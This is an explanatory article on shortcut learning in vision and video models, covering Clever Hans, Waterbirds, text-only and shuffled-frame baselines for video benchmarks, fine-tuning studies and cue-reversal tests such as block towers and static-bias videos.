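# Shortcut learning in vision models and the adversarial test videos used to detect it

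## What a shortcut is and why a test score can hide it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the data, rather than on what makes the answer right. The standard example is a model that finds cows in photographs by looking for grass. In models that answer questions about video, the cue may be the background, an object's appearance or the wording of the question. Such a model can score well on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models) while missing most of what happens in the clips. Researchers look for shortcuts with adversarial test videos, which they choose or build so that the suspected cue is misleading or uninformative.

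The best-known case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and got nearly all of them right, whether the question was a sum, a date or a chord. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, reports the results of controlled tests held that October and November. Shown cards with numerals on them, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of trials in which he could still see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started Hans tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the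 answer, which stopped him. The daily exhibitions could hardly have exposed this, because the questioner normally knew the answer.

### Rules that pass and rules that should

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more demanding conditions. A decision rule here is whatever relation between input and answer the network learned in training.

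The definition depends on how people normally test models. They collect one pool of data, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. The second part is an ordinary, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), test set. It comes from the same distribution as the training data, so any cue that worked in training still works there. A shifted, or "out-of-distribution", test set changes or breaks the correlations of the training data.

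As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape, so it had been using position to classify the images.

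Their classification groups rules by which datasets they work on. The rule "say star whenever there is a white pixel" already fails on the training data, since moons have white pixels too. An overfitting rule gets the training images right but new images of the same kind wrong; a lookup table of the training images would be the extreme case. A rule based on position works on the training data and the ordinary test set but fails on the shifted one, which makes it a shortcut. Shape, the intended basis, works on all of them. Counting white pixels would also be a shortcut, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A shifted test exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it changes, so one that moved the shapes without resizing them would miss the pixel-counting rule.

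### The arithmetic of a 95% cue

Suppose a model must sort pictures into waterbirds and landbirds, equally common, and the background (water or land) agrees with the bird in 95% of the training items and 95% of the ordinary test items. Any model's score is then

score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the share of items in which background and bird agree, *a* is the model's accuracy on those items, and *c* is its accuracy on the items in which they conflict. A rule that reads only the background has *a* = 100% and *c* = 0. Here is that rule beside two others, on three test sets that differ only in *p*.

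| Rule | Ordinary test set (*p* = 95%) | Background and bird independent (*p* = 50%) | Agreement reversed (*p* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Reads only the bird, right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uses both: 99% right on agreeing items, 60% on conflicting ones | 97% | 80% | 62% |

The first two rules get the same score on the ordinary test set, and the third scores higher than both.

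The third row is close to what happens in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. About 95% of the 4,795 training images had the matching background, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network, trained until it got every training image right, scored 97.3% on average for the training distribution and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would have scored about zero on that group, so this one was also using the bird, but not enough. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network relied almost entirely on the background and its score on the worst group fell to 6.7%, but the average fell only 3.5 points, to 93.8%.

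Researchers still use the dataset and still find the gap. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% on the worst group after training on a random subset of the images, and 63.7% when the subset included more of the conflicting images.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on the training data. A cue that is right 95% of the time removes most of that error quickly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) shows that a network trained on coloured handwritten digits picks up the colour early in training, and the digit becomes dominant only later.

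Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that networks often don't favour the more reliable cue. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a potential shortcut that was right less often, then amplified the shortcut's signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut. In an image version, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square were each correlated with the label. A standard image network relied on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may be part of why backgrounds, which fill so much of a picture, are such effective shortcuts.

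Linear networks showed little of the effect, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and depth made it worse. For a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units (a common nonlinearity), Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*. Here *a* is the feature's scale in the input, and *μ* is the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows as the feature becomes more predictive. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* about 1.24 times that of a feature that is right 85% of the time. Under this rule, the output is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times as large. The derivation rests on several approximations, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a prediction for any real model.

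When two features are correlated and both carry information, the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias as reliance on a feature beyond that of the optimal classifier, and they still find a lot of it on Waterbirds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. This raised accuracy on images where the bird and background matched and lowered it on images where they conflicted, far more than it would have for an optimal classifier.

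The effect of the training recipe is less settled. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a small white patch in each training image, at a position that indicated the class. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much lower on images without it. Vision transformers were affected most and convolutional networks least, and high learning rates made the problem worse. Li and colleagues report that the noisier training produced by smaller batches of examples reduces shortcut bias. A higher learning rate usually makes training noisier too, so the two findings seem to conflict. Both come from small datasets and provide little evidence about large video models.

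### What "causal" means, and what video adds

A cue is non-causal if it is correlated with the right answer in a dataset but changing the cue alone would not change the right answer. For example, a mallard moved to a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Swapping the token would not change whether the patient had pneumonia. "Causal" here refers to what determines the right answer. The problem was that the token, though non-causal in this sense, had a large causal effect on the detector's output.

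Not everyone defines shortcuts this way. Li and colleagues count three usages in the literature: a feature that fails under a shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and a feature that is brittle under small perturbations. These definitions mostly pick out the same cues, but they sometimes disagree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), for example, uses a purely statistical definition, on which a spurious feature adds information about the target during training but none once the model is in use. On that definition, grass is not a spurious feature for a cow detector used only in pastures. On the causal definition, grass is still a shortcut there, even if it hasn't led to errors yet. The causal definition is more useful for someone building test videos, who can use it to decide what to change. If they alter the cue and leave the cause alone,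 the correct answer stays the same.

Video makes another shortcut possible, called static bias, in which a model relies on background or object appearance when the task is about motion. A photograph of a bird contains everything that decides its label, but a question about a video often depends on change over time, and a single frame may only suggest the answer. If a clip of someone opening a door is played backwards, every frame is the same, but the door is now closing. A model that looks at one frame cannot distinguish the two, yet it will score well if most of the doors in the dataset happen to be opening.

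Predicting an outcome from a single frame is sometimes legitimate. Whether a tower of blocks will stand depends largely on how the blocks sit at the start, so a model that judges this from the first frame may be working as intended. The frame becomes a shortcut when its appearance merely correlates with the outcome. A model can also use the question as a shortcut and answer without any images. Geirhos and colleagues recommended checking whether a model could answer questions about a film it had never been shown, and audits of current video benchmarks use much the same check.

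### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In much of machine learning, an adversarial example is an image with tiny pixel changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker computes those changes for a particular model. In "adversarial test video", the word describes an item designed so that relying on a certain cue leads to a wrong answer. Its designer has to guess which cue models use but needs no access to any model's workings, and the change may be plainly visible. *Noise or Signal* (2020) uses the word this way for "adversarial backgrounds" that do not match the object in front of them. The two senses are related because invisible pixel patterns can also be predictive cues, and Geirhos and colleagues interpret pixel attacks as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. However, a model trained to resist pixel attacks could still use grass as a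 cue.

A designer who suspects a cue can do three things to it.

**Reversing the cue** makes it point to a wrong answer. *Noise or Signal* does this by putting objects of one class on backgrounds from the next class in the list. Pfungst did it to Hans when he asked for three plus four, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. Reversal gives the clearest signal because following the cue leads to a score below chance, which guessing does not. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow verbal instructions, directly measures cue-driven errors with a "shortcut rate", the share of shifted trials in which the robot attempts the task that the visual cue suggests. This separates following the cue from ordinary clumsiness. Reversal's weakness is that the cue still carries information. In the bird example, a rule that always gave the opposite of the answer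 the background suggests would score 95% on the reversed set.

A test can make the cue **uninformative** by varying it independently of the answer. In the Waterbirds test images, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes them, each kind of bird appears half the time on land and half the time on water. Hans was tested in a similar way, by a questioner who did not know the answer. A rule based only on the cue then scores at chance, and so does the opposite rule. But a model with no grasp of the task also scores at chance, so the score means little without a result on ordinary items for comparison.

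One way to test for a shortcut is to **hold the suspected cue constant**, so that it is the same whatever the right answer is. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) cuts objects out of their scenes and places them on plain black or white backgrounds. When a questioner stayed upright throughout, the horse Clever Hans did not tap, whatever the question. In video, nearly everything visible can be held constant by using two clips with the same room, objects and question but different endings. A rule that uses only what the clips share must give the same answer for both, so it gets exactly one wrong.

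## Answering from the text, one frame or the background

The simplest way to test whether answering a benchmark question requires the video is to remove it and see if a model can still answer. A model's score under this kind of restriction is called a baseline. The text-only baseline gives the model only the question and answer options, the single-frame baseline adds one frame, and the shuffled-frame baseline provides the frames in random order. If a restricted model does nearly as well as one with the whole video, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model followed the video.

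Earlier audits each ran one or two of these checks on a few benchmarks. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran five groups of checks on 115 benchmarks. The researchers counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, found public data for 342, and kept the 115 that were multiple choice, in English and usable without sound. They took 300 questions from each, or all of them if there were fewer. They call a model or rule with restricted access an attacker, and sort attackers into five levels.

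| Level | What the level adds for attackers | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | 17 |
| Text | The question | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or one continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

For comparison, a reference model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the same questions with 32 frames of the video in the right order. (It got 128 frames on long-video benchmarks where 32 left it close to chance.) A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where

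accuracy of the best attacker so far ≥ accuracy of the reference model − 5 percentage points.

Five points is about the sampling error of a score on 300 questions. On 35 benchmarks (30%), an attacker that received no frames met this condition. On another 42, an attacker met it only when given some degraded form of the video.

The rule compares attackers with the reference model, not with chance, so a benchmark can break for two reasons. Its questions may leak their answers, or they may be so hard that the reference model barely beats guessing, so an attacker that guesses will already be within five points of it. Song and colleagues report that breaks at the options level were especially common where the reference model was near chance, which means some of those 17 benchmarks may have broken because their questions are hard. At the text level, the reference model mostly scored far above chance,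 so those breaks are better evidence of a shortcut.

### The question and its options

A model can sometimes pick the correct answer from the answer options alone. Given only the options, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored significantly above chance on 78 of 115 benchmarks, by up to 63 points. It got 240 of 300 items right on ExAct, which asks for expert assessments of how well someone performs a skill. One ExAct item offers five comments on a basketball shot, and a model can find the correct one without knowing anything about basketball, because it is the only one that refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. The other four refer to "the player" and give a reason for the advice.

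Adding the question raised the largest margin to 71 points. In MMR-V, a benchmark of reasoning about videos, one item asks for a suitable title and gives eleven options. Ten are generic phrases about ratings, technology or the workplace, and only one names a television series, *Black Mirror*. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both chose that option without the video. On four benchmarks, the better text-only model outscored the reference model that had the video.

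This problem seems to be getting worse. Text-only models broke 12 of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1 of the 26 older ones. Song and colleagues point out that recent benchmarks often use language models to write or refine the questions and answers, which can make it possible to work out an answer from the text and can leave recurring patterns in the options.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, looked at six benchmarks more closely, removing or altering one part of the input at a time. They range from NExT-QA, about everyday actions in short clips, to LVBench, which uses very long videos. These are the scores of Gemini 3.6 Flash, in per cent:

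| Benchmark | Chance | No question or options | No video | Everything | Options shuffled | Options numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 20.5 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 37.7 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
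| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 |

Without the video the model kept 51% of its score on average. That figure overstates the problem, because some of what it kept is luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and the share it knows without the video, divided by the share it knows with it, is

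(text-only accuracy − *c*) / (full accuracy − *c*).

By this measure the model kept 29% on average, from 45% on EgoSchema down to 12% on Perception Test. The corrected figure is fairer than the uncorrected one, although the correction simplifies how real models behave by treating every answer as either known or guessed.

Replacing the video with a silent black screen gave nearly the same scores as leaving it out. Faulty answer keys don't explain the gap between scores with and without the video either. After human annotators corrected about a fifth of LVBench's keys, the model still scored about 43 points higher with the video than without it.

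Simple rules can produce some of the text-only advantage without a model. Piercy and colleagues tried five fixed rules, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. Gemini beat the best rule on all six benchmarks, so it was presumably also using knowledge of what usually happens in the situations the questions describe.

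The "no question" column shows results with both the question and the options removed, leaving only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter. This tests whether a model can score better by favouring certain letters, and the models could not. The first two levels of the Video-Index audit measure how much the question adds to the options, which this condition doesn't.

Shuffling or numbering the options changed no score by more than 1.3 points, so Gemini was choosing by content, not position. But many individual answers can change even when the score is stable. When Song and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the same questions with the options in eight different orders, its accuracy typically varied by 5 points, but its answer changed on 37% of the items in the median benchmark.

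A scorer that is too strict about answer format can make a benchmark look immune to guessing from the text. QBench-Video's official scorer gave one text-only run 17.3%, far below chance, because it accepted only a bare letter and 562 of the model's 868 answers were a letter in parentheses. When those answers were counted, the same run scored 50.8%.

One remedy is to drop the options and ask for a free answer. On EgoSchema this cut Gemini's score from 80.6% to 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on which of two language models marked the answers. Not all of that drop can be attributed to shortcuts, because writing an answer is harder than recognising one and the marking is uncertain. Piercy and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on agents, systems that search a video in several steps before answering. They let the agents search without the options and showed them the options only at the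 last step. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the usual multiple-choice score. The options helped the agents mostly to choose an answer, and much less to decide where to look. An agent can still exploit a pattern in the options at the last step.

### Questions the model has met before

TimeScope, a benchmark of long videos, contains two copies of a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. One copy comes with a three-minute video and the other with an hour-long video, but the six options and the answer are the same. A rule that copies the answer from the most similar earlier question gets the second one right without using the video. Other attacks that used a benchmark's other items, including one with a small model trained on some of the benchmark's own questions, broke five more benchmarks. Song and colleagues found that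 near-duplicate questions, which such attacks can exploit, made up at least half the items in 63 benchmarks.

Training can also expose a model to test items, since many benchmarks are public and developers of proprietary models rarely disclose their training data in full. None of the baselines isolates the effect of this exposure, because a model may beat chance without the video through memorised answers, general knowledge of the world or badly written options. For this reason, Piercy and colleagues decline to infer memorisation from text-only scores. Their shuffling test does provide evidence against memorised answer letters, since a model that had memorised the letter C would fail once the right answer moved to B, but it cannot rule out memorisation of the answer's wording.

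A benchmark's age doesn't reliably indicate whether models can answer it from text alone. Among Piercy and colleagues' six benchmarks, the two oldest (2021 and 2023) have the largest text-only margins. Either exposure during training or less careful construction could explain this. But in the much larger Video-Index audit, newer benchmarks are more often answerable from text alone.

### One frame, or a list of objects

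Song and colleagues compared the visual baselines on 78 benchmarks that remained after the earlier levels. The single-frame baseline scored within five points of the reference model on only 8 of them. Its median gain over the text-only model was 3.3 points. However, a badly chosen frame can make a question look as if it needs the whole video.

Claude Opus 5 did better when it answered from captions, which a small model wrote for each of the 32 frames separately, without seeing the question. Its score came within five points of the reference on 23 of the 78 benchmarks and beat it on 9, which probably reflects differences between the two models as well as the questions. One NExT-QA item asks why a blade stopped moving at the end. The captions describe a man with a small drone and later an object on a white platform. They never mention the baby, lady or girl named in three of the other options,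 and Claude correctly answered that the man had stopped it. Given one frame, it answered that the battery was dead. Captions of 32 moments can record change over time, so a benchmark that can be answered from captions may still depend on what happens in the video, but not on details that a rough description would miss.

The suspicion that models recognise actions by their surroundings is much older than these benchmarks. *RESOUND* (2018) treated static bias in action datasets as something to measure. The idea is to choose a representation, meaning some limited kind of information about a video, and ask how well a classifier could do with that alone. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, adopt its notation and write the bias of a dataset *D* towards a representation *φ* as

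*M*(*D*, *φ*) = the highest accuracy on *D* of any model that uses only *φ*.

If *φ* is the list of visible objects and *M* is high, a model can score well on the dataset by recognizing objects, even if the labels describe actions. Nobody can try every possible model, so researchers estimate *M* from one or a few.

*RESOUND* also introduced Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives. The pool and board look much the same in every video, so the background reveals little about which dive is being performed. Other researchers edited existing videos. Some cut out the people and placed them on a grey or black background, while others removed the people to test whether a model could recognise the action from the background alone. These edits can leave traces that a model might pick up, and specialised datasets like Diving48 are poorly suited to testing general-purpose models.

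Shvetsova and colleagues turn the videos into text instead of editing them. One model describes each frame, a language model reduces the description to the objects in it, and a third model tries to name the action from that list. The activity is easy to guess from "person, makeup brush, makeup sponge, makeup palette" but not from "person, stage, wall, curtain". The same procedure can keep only the activities or only the verbs, and it can use the middle frame, the most informative frame, an average over frames, or the full sequence. The most informative frame is the one that scores best against the right answer, so its score is an upper limit that a model choosing its own frame without the answer could not count on reaching.

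They applied the method to six action-classification and six video-retrieval datasets and found that, for many of the test videos, the objects alone were enough to predict the correct label. They separate two sources of this bias. Common-sense bias is what a model can exploit without training on the dataset, such as predicting "playing piano" from a piano, and they measure it with a model that has had no such training. Dataset bias can be exploited only by a model that has learned which objects happen to accompany which labels in that dataset, such as a mirror or a bunch of flowers with "apply makeup", and they measure it with a simple classifier trained on the dataset. Both kinds of cue are non-causal, since someone polishing a piano isn't playing it, but the piano will still be a decent guide to the label in other datasets, while the flowers probably won't.

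They then removed the test videos with the strongest object bias and tested 30 video models on the rest. Performance dropped, though in action classification it dropped less for larger models and those trained on more data. Performance would probably drop even for models that follow the action, because videos with telltale objects are easier for any model. Shvetsova and colleagues acknowledge that a strong object bias is not necessarily a flaw in a dataset, since recognising objects is part of understanding most videos. The bias is a problem when people cite the score as evidence of something other than object recognition.

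### Frames in the wrong order

The shuffled-frame baseline targets questions about time. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran both tests at this level, models kept a median 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when given only one continuous tenth of the video. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered a question from MVBench, a general video benchmark, about what a person will do next, whether or not the frames were in order.

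The 96% is weak evidence because it is a share of raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 60% on two-option questions and is then reduced to guessing will still score about 50%, and so retain 83% of its accuracy. Shuffled frames also contain clues to their original order. A person shown photographs of a whole cake and a cut one can tell which came first, and a model may be able to do the same.

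Losing accuracy after shuffling is more informative. Of 15 benchmarks whose creators claim to test temporal reasoning, 6 kept more than 90% of the score after shuffling. Only 7 of the 15 survived the earlier levels, and shuffling lowered the score by at least a quarter on 6 of those 7. Among the 18 benchmarks that Song and colleagues classed as temporal based on their items, 10 survived every attack, but 6 failed because models could answer from the options alone, which can happen even when all the questions are about order.

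### From 381,614 questions to 840

Song and colleagues also screened 381,614 individual items from 112 of the benchmarks. They discarded any that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or one frame, and any that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, shuffled or in order. This removed 76% of the distinct questions.

The 76% can include lucky guesses and easy questions, so it isn't the share of questions that contain a shortcut. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question include at least one right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The match is a coincidence, since the attempts were not independent and the number of options varies, but it shows how much a filter like this can remove by luck. The filter also removes questions answered correctly from 32 frames in the right order, which makes them easy but doesn't involve a shortcut.

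From the remaining items, they selected the 840 hardest whose answers Claude Opus 5 could confirm from the frames, and released them as a new benchmark, also called Video-Index. Nine open models scored between 9% and 19% on it with the video. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with a fixed set of frames and 21.3% from the text alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to search the video, scored 79.3%, compared with 18.7% from the text alone. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. The text-only scores are low partly because the selection favoured questions that text-only attackers had got wrong.

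### Answerable without the video, or answered without it

These baselines show which shortcuts a benchmark allows, but not whether a model takes them when it has the video. Claude Opus 5 can choose the *Black Mirror* title from the text, but this doesn't prove that Gemini chose it that way when it had the video, or even that Claude would. Someone who could guess that a person seated at a piano is playing it may still look before answering. Two models could both score 60% with the video and 40% without, even if one ignores the video whenever the text suggests an answer and the other always checks it. These baselines can't distinguish them. Piercy and colleagues accept that their tests limit the information an answer could have drawn on and do not reveal what the model used. A low text-only score also rules out only the shortcuts that the text-only models were able to find.

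In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) followed one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. They used clips from Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling everyday objects, designed to be almost free of scene cues. Each question offers descriptions with the same objects but different events, such as moving a cup left or moving it right. They removed every question that the original model answered correctly from the text in all three tries. They then fine-tuned it on about 57,000 of the remaining questions and tested it on new ones and on Perception Test, a set of short filmed scenes with differently worded questions, which they filtered in the same way.

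| Test | Input | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Video and text | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| Something-Something v2 | Text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Video and text | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Perception Test | Text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

The training dataset was built to remove static bias, but the model learned to answer from the text, even though before training it could not reliably answer any of the questions that way. The same happened with all seven models tested, from the first pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 training questions. Changing the position of the right answer every time made almost no difference, so the cue must lie in the wording of the options.

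Fine-tuning left the ordinary score on Perception Test about the same, but the advantage of having the video shrank from 39.8 points to 22.8. Shin and colleagues think the model lost some answers that it used to get from the video and gained as many from the text. Accuracy doesn't reveal such a change because it counts right answers however the model reached them.

The shrinking gap alone does not establish this. The model might have learned to answer from the text some questions it could already answer from the video, and might still use the video when it has one. The filter also explains part of the text-only rise. Questions in the original Perception Test have three options, so guessing should score about 33%. The original model scored 21.3% only because the filter had removed questions it got right, so a model guessing at random would score about 12 points higher without having learned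 anything. The rest of the rise puts the score about 5 points above chance. The evidence from Something-Something is much stronger, because the text-only score there ended at nearly twice chance.

Two further results support their reading. The first is that, on Perception Test, the fine-tuned model had mostly settled on an answer from the text alone. Shin and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, from 0% when it was certain of one to 100% when all were equally likely. The figure was 33% without the video and 14% with it.

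The second piece of evidence comes from changing the training. The researchers recorded the original model's internal activity on text-only questions and found that about 7% of the directions carried 95% of it. After every fine-tuning step, they removed the part of the update that would change the model's response along those directions. Accuracy on Something-Something was almost the same, at 89.2%, but the text-only gain fell from 30.5 points to 6.0. Blocking an equal number of random directions had no such effect. On Perception Test this version scored 64.3%, about three points more than the ordinary fine-tuned model, and its uncertainty without the video was 81%. If answering from the text had been helping on Perception Test, blocking it should have lowered the score.

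The Perception Test result is the most extreme. On four of five other unfamiliar benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy as well as the text-only score, by as much as 11.8 points on AoTBench, which tests whether models can tell which way time is running. The restricted version still did better on all five.

Shin and colleagues do not regard every use of the text as a fault. A model that starts with an expectation about the answer and then corrects it from the video is following good statistical reasoning. They ask where the expectation comes from and whether the video still affects the decision. The original model's learned associations between actions and objects are a useful prior, because they apply wherever the same actions go with the same objects. A wording pattern specific to one dataset holds only there, and it becomes harmful when the model relies on it instead of the video.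 On Something-Something, the advantage of having the video grew after fine-tuning, from 29.8 points to 39.8, so within that dataset the model was getting more from both the text and the video.

A prior that is usually right still leads to wrong answers if the video can't override it. One of the 840 Video-Index items shows a butterfly's emergence played backwards, and the model must say what transformation is occurring. All nine open models, and Claude Opus 5 with a fixed set of frames, answered that the insect turns into a butterfly.

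## Tests in which the visible cue points to the wrong answer

To find out which cue a model follows when it does have the video, a cue-reversal test leaves the whole input in place and makes the suspected cue disagree with the right answer. Designing one takes four steps:

1. Name the cue, and state the rule that a model using only this cue would follow.
2. Give every item two labels, the right answer and the answer that rule would give.
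3. Collect or build items on which the labels agree and items on which they disagree, as similar as possible in other respects.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

The gap between the two accuracies measures how much the model relies on the cue. In the earlier bird example, the gap is 100 points for a rule that uses only the background. But the gap can be misleading if the conflicting items are also harder for some other reason, which is often difficult to rule out. When a question has several possible answers, it also helps to count how often the model gives the one the cue points to, as the shortcut rate for robots does.

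### Block towers

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, carried out all four steps on still images of block towers. Their network, a standard image classifier called Inception-v4, had to predict from a single image whether the tower would fall.

The right answer depends on whether the tower is globally stable, meaning that at every interface between two blocks, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area where the two blocks touch. The suspected cue is local stability, meaning that each block would stay in place on the block below if nothing were on top of it.

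A tower can stand even when one block's centre lies beyond the edge of the block below, because the blocks above can act as a counterweight. Take three equally heavy blocks, each 2 units wide, with their centres at horizontal positions 0, 1.2 and 0.4 from the bottom up. The base extends from −1 to 1 and the middle block from 0.2 to 2.2, so they touch between 0.2 and 1. The middle block's centre, at 1.2, is outside that area, so the block would tip off the base on its own. But the upper two blocks together have their centre of mass at (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8, which is inside the area. The top block's centre is also over the middle block, so the tower stands.

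Combining the two labels gives four types of tower. Here is an example of each, with blocks of the same size and weight:

| Centres, from the bottom up | Local stability | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0.2 | Stable | Stands | Easy |
| 0, 1.2, 1.4 | Unstable | Falls | Easy |
| 0, 0.8, 1.6 | Stable | Falls | Hard |
| 0, 1.2, 0.4 | Unstable | Stands | Hard |

The local cue always gives the right answer on easy towers and the wrong answer on hard towers. Fuchs and colleagues generated 4,000 tower scenarios with a physics simulator, then trained the network on all four types, on easy towers only, or on hard towers only. After each kind of training, they tested it on all four types.

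When trained on the full training set, the network averaged 96% accuracy, with error rates of 2% on easy towers and 6% on hard ones. Local stability did not predict the answer in this balanced set, so the remaining gap might mean only that hard towers are harder to judge, because the network has to weigh several blocks against each other.

When trained only on easy towers, the network averaged 82% accuracy. It got 66% of the hard towers right, and its error rate was 13 times as high on them as on easy ones. The types of test tower were the same as before, so their difficulty can't explain why the gap grew so much. Nothing in the training labels distinguished the local cue from the real criterion, but the network was not following the cue alone, because it would then have got every hard tower wrong.

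The network averaged 51% across all four types when trained only on hard towers. Fuchs and colleagues describe this as random guessing and conclude that the task is much harder to learn when the cue always points the wrong way. The average is ambiguous, though, because a network that had learned to answer the opposite of the cue would also average about 50%.

### Repairing the tower network

Fuchs and colleagues tried to correct both failures with what they call a neural stethoscope. This is a small two-layer network that takes the main network's internal features as input and tries to answer a second question from them. The main network then trains to reduce

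*L* = *L*(main) + *λ* × *L*(stethoscope)

where *L*(main) is its own error on global stability and *L*(stethoscope) is the small network's error on the second question. If *λ* is zero, the stethoscope only measures what information the features make available. If *λ* is positive, the main network learns features that help the stethoscope, which is auxiliary training. If *λ* is negative, it learns features that hinder the stethoscope, while the stethoscope still tries to answer correctly. Fuchs and colleagues call this adversarial training, and here the word means that two networks train against each other.

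Auxiliary training raised the average accuracy of the network trained only on hard towers from 51% to 90%. In this training, the stethoscope had to predict the interface at which a collapse would start. The pictures therefore contained enough information for the network to reach 90%. But this result doesn't show that the local cue had caused the low accuracy, because the labels for the stethoscope's task also gave the network information about which part of the tower mattered.

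The adversarial repair is better evidence about the cue. Fuchs and colleagues took the network trained on easy towers and trained the stethoscope to detect local instability. As the main network learned to hinder the stethoscope, accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, and accuracy on easy towers stayed high. The stethoscope's training pictures included hard towers, labelled only for local stability, so the main network might simply have benefited from more varied pictures. To check, the researchers used the same pictures and labels with a positive *λ*, and accuracy on hard towers fell. The gain must therefore have come from suppressing the cue, which confirms that the network had been relying on it.

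The repaired network still encoded the cue. When Fuchs and colleagues froze it and kept training the stethoscope, the stethoscope recovered its original accuracy on local stability. They think adversarial training kept changing how the features encoded the cue, which made it harder to use for both the stethoscope and the part of the main network that gives the answer. To use the method, someone must also identify and label the cue and choose the weight *λ* carefully. When *λ* was too large, training favored making the stethoscope fail over judging towers correctly.

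### A moving person and a motionless one

A test video can show one action through motion while a still figure in it suggests another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) made such videos in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* to test action recognition, in which a model has to name what someone is doing. They cut the moving person out of a test clip and placed that person on a background of wavy stripes, which suggests no action. They then took a single frame from another randomly chosen clip, cut out the person in it, and pasted that motionless figure into every frame of the test clip. The finished clip might show someone walking beside a motionless golfer. The correct answer is the moving person's action.

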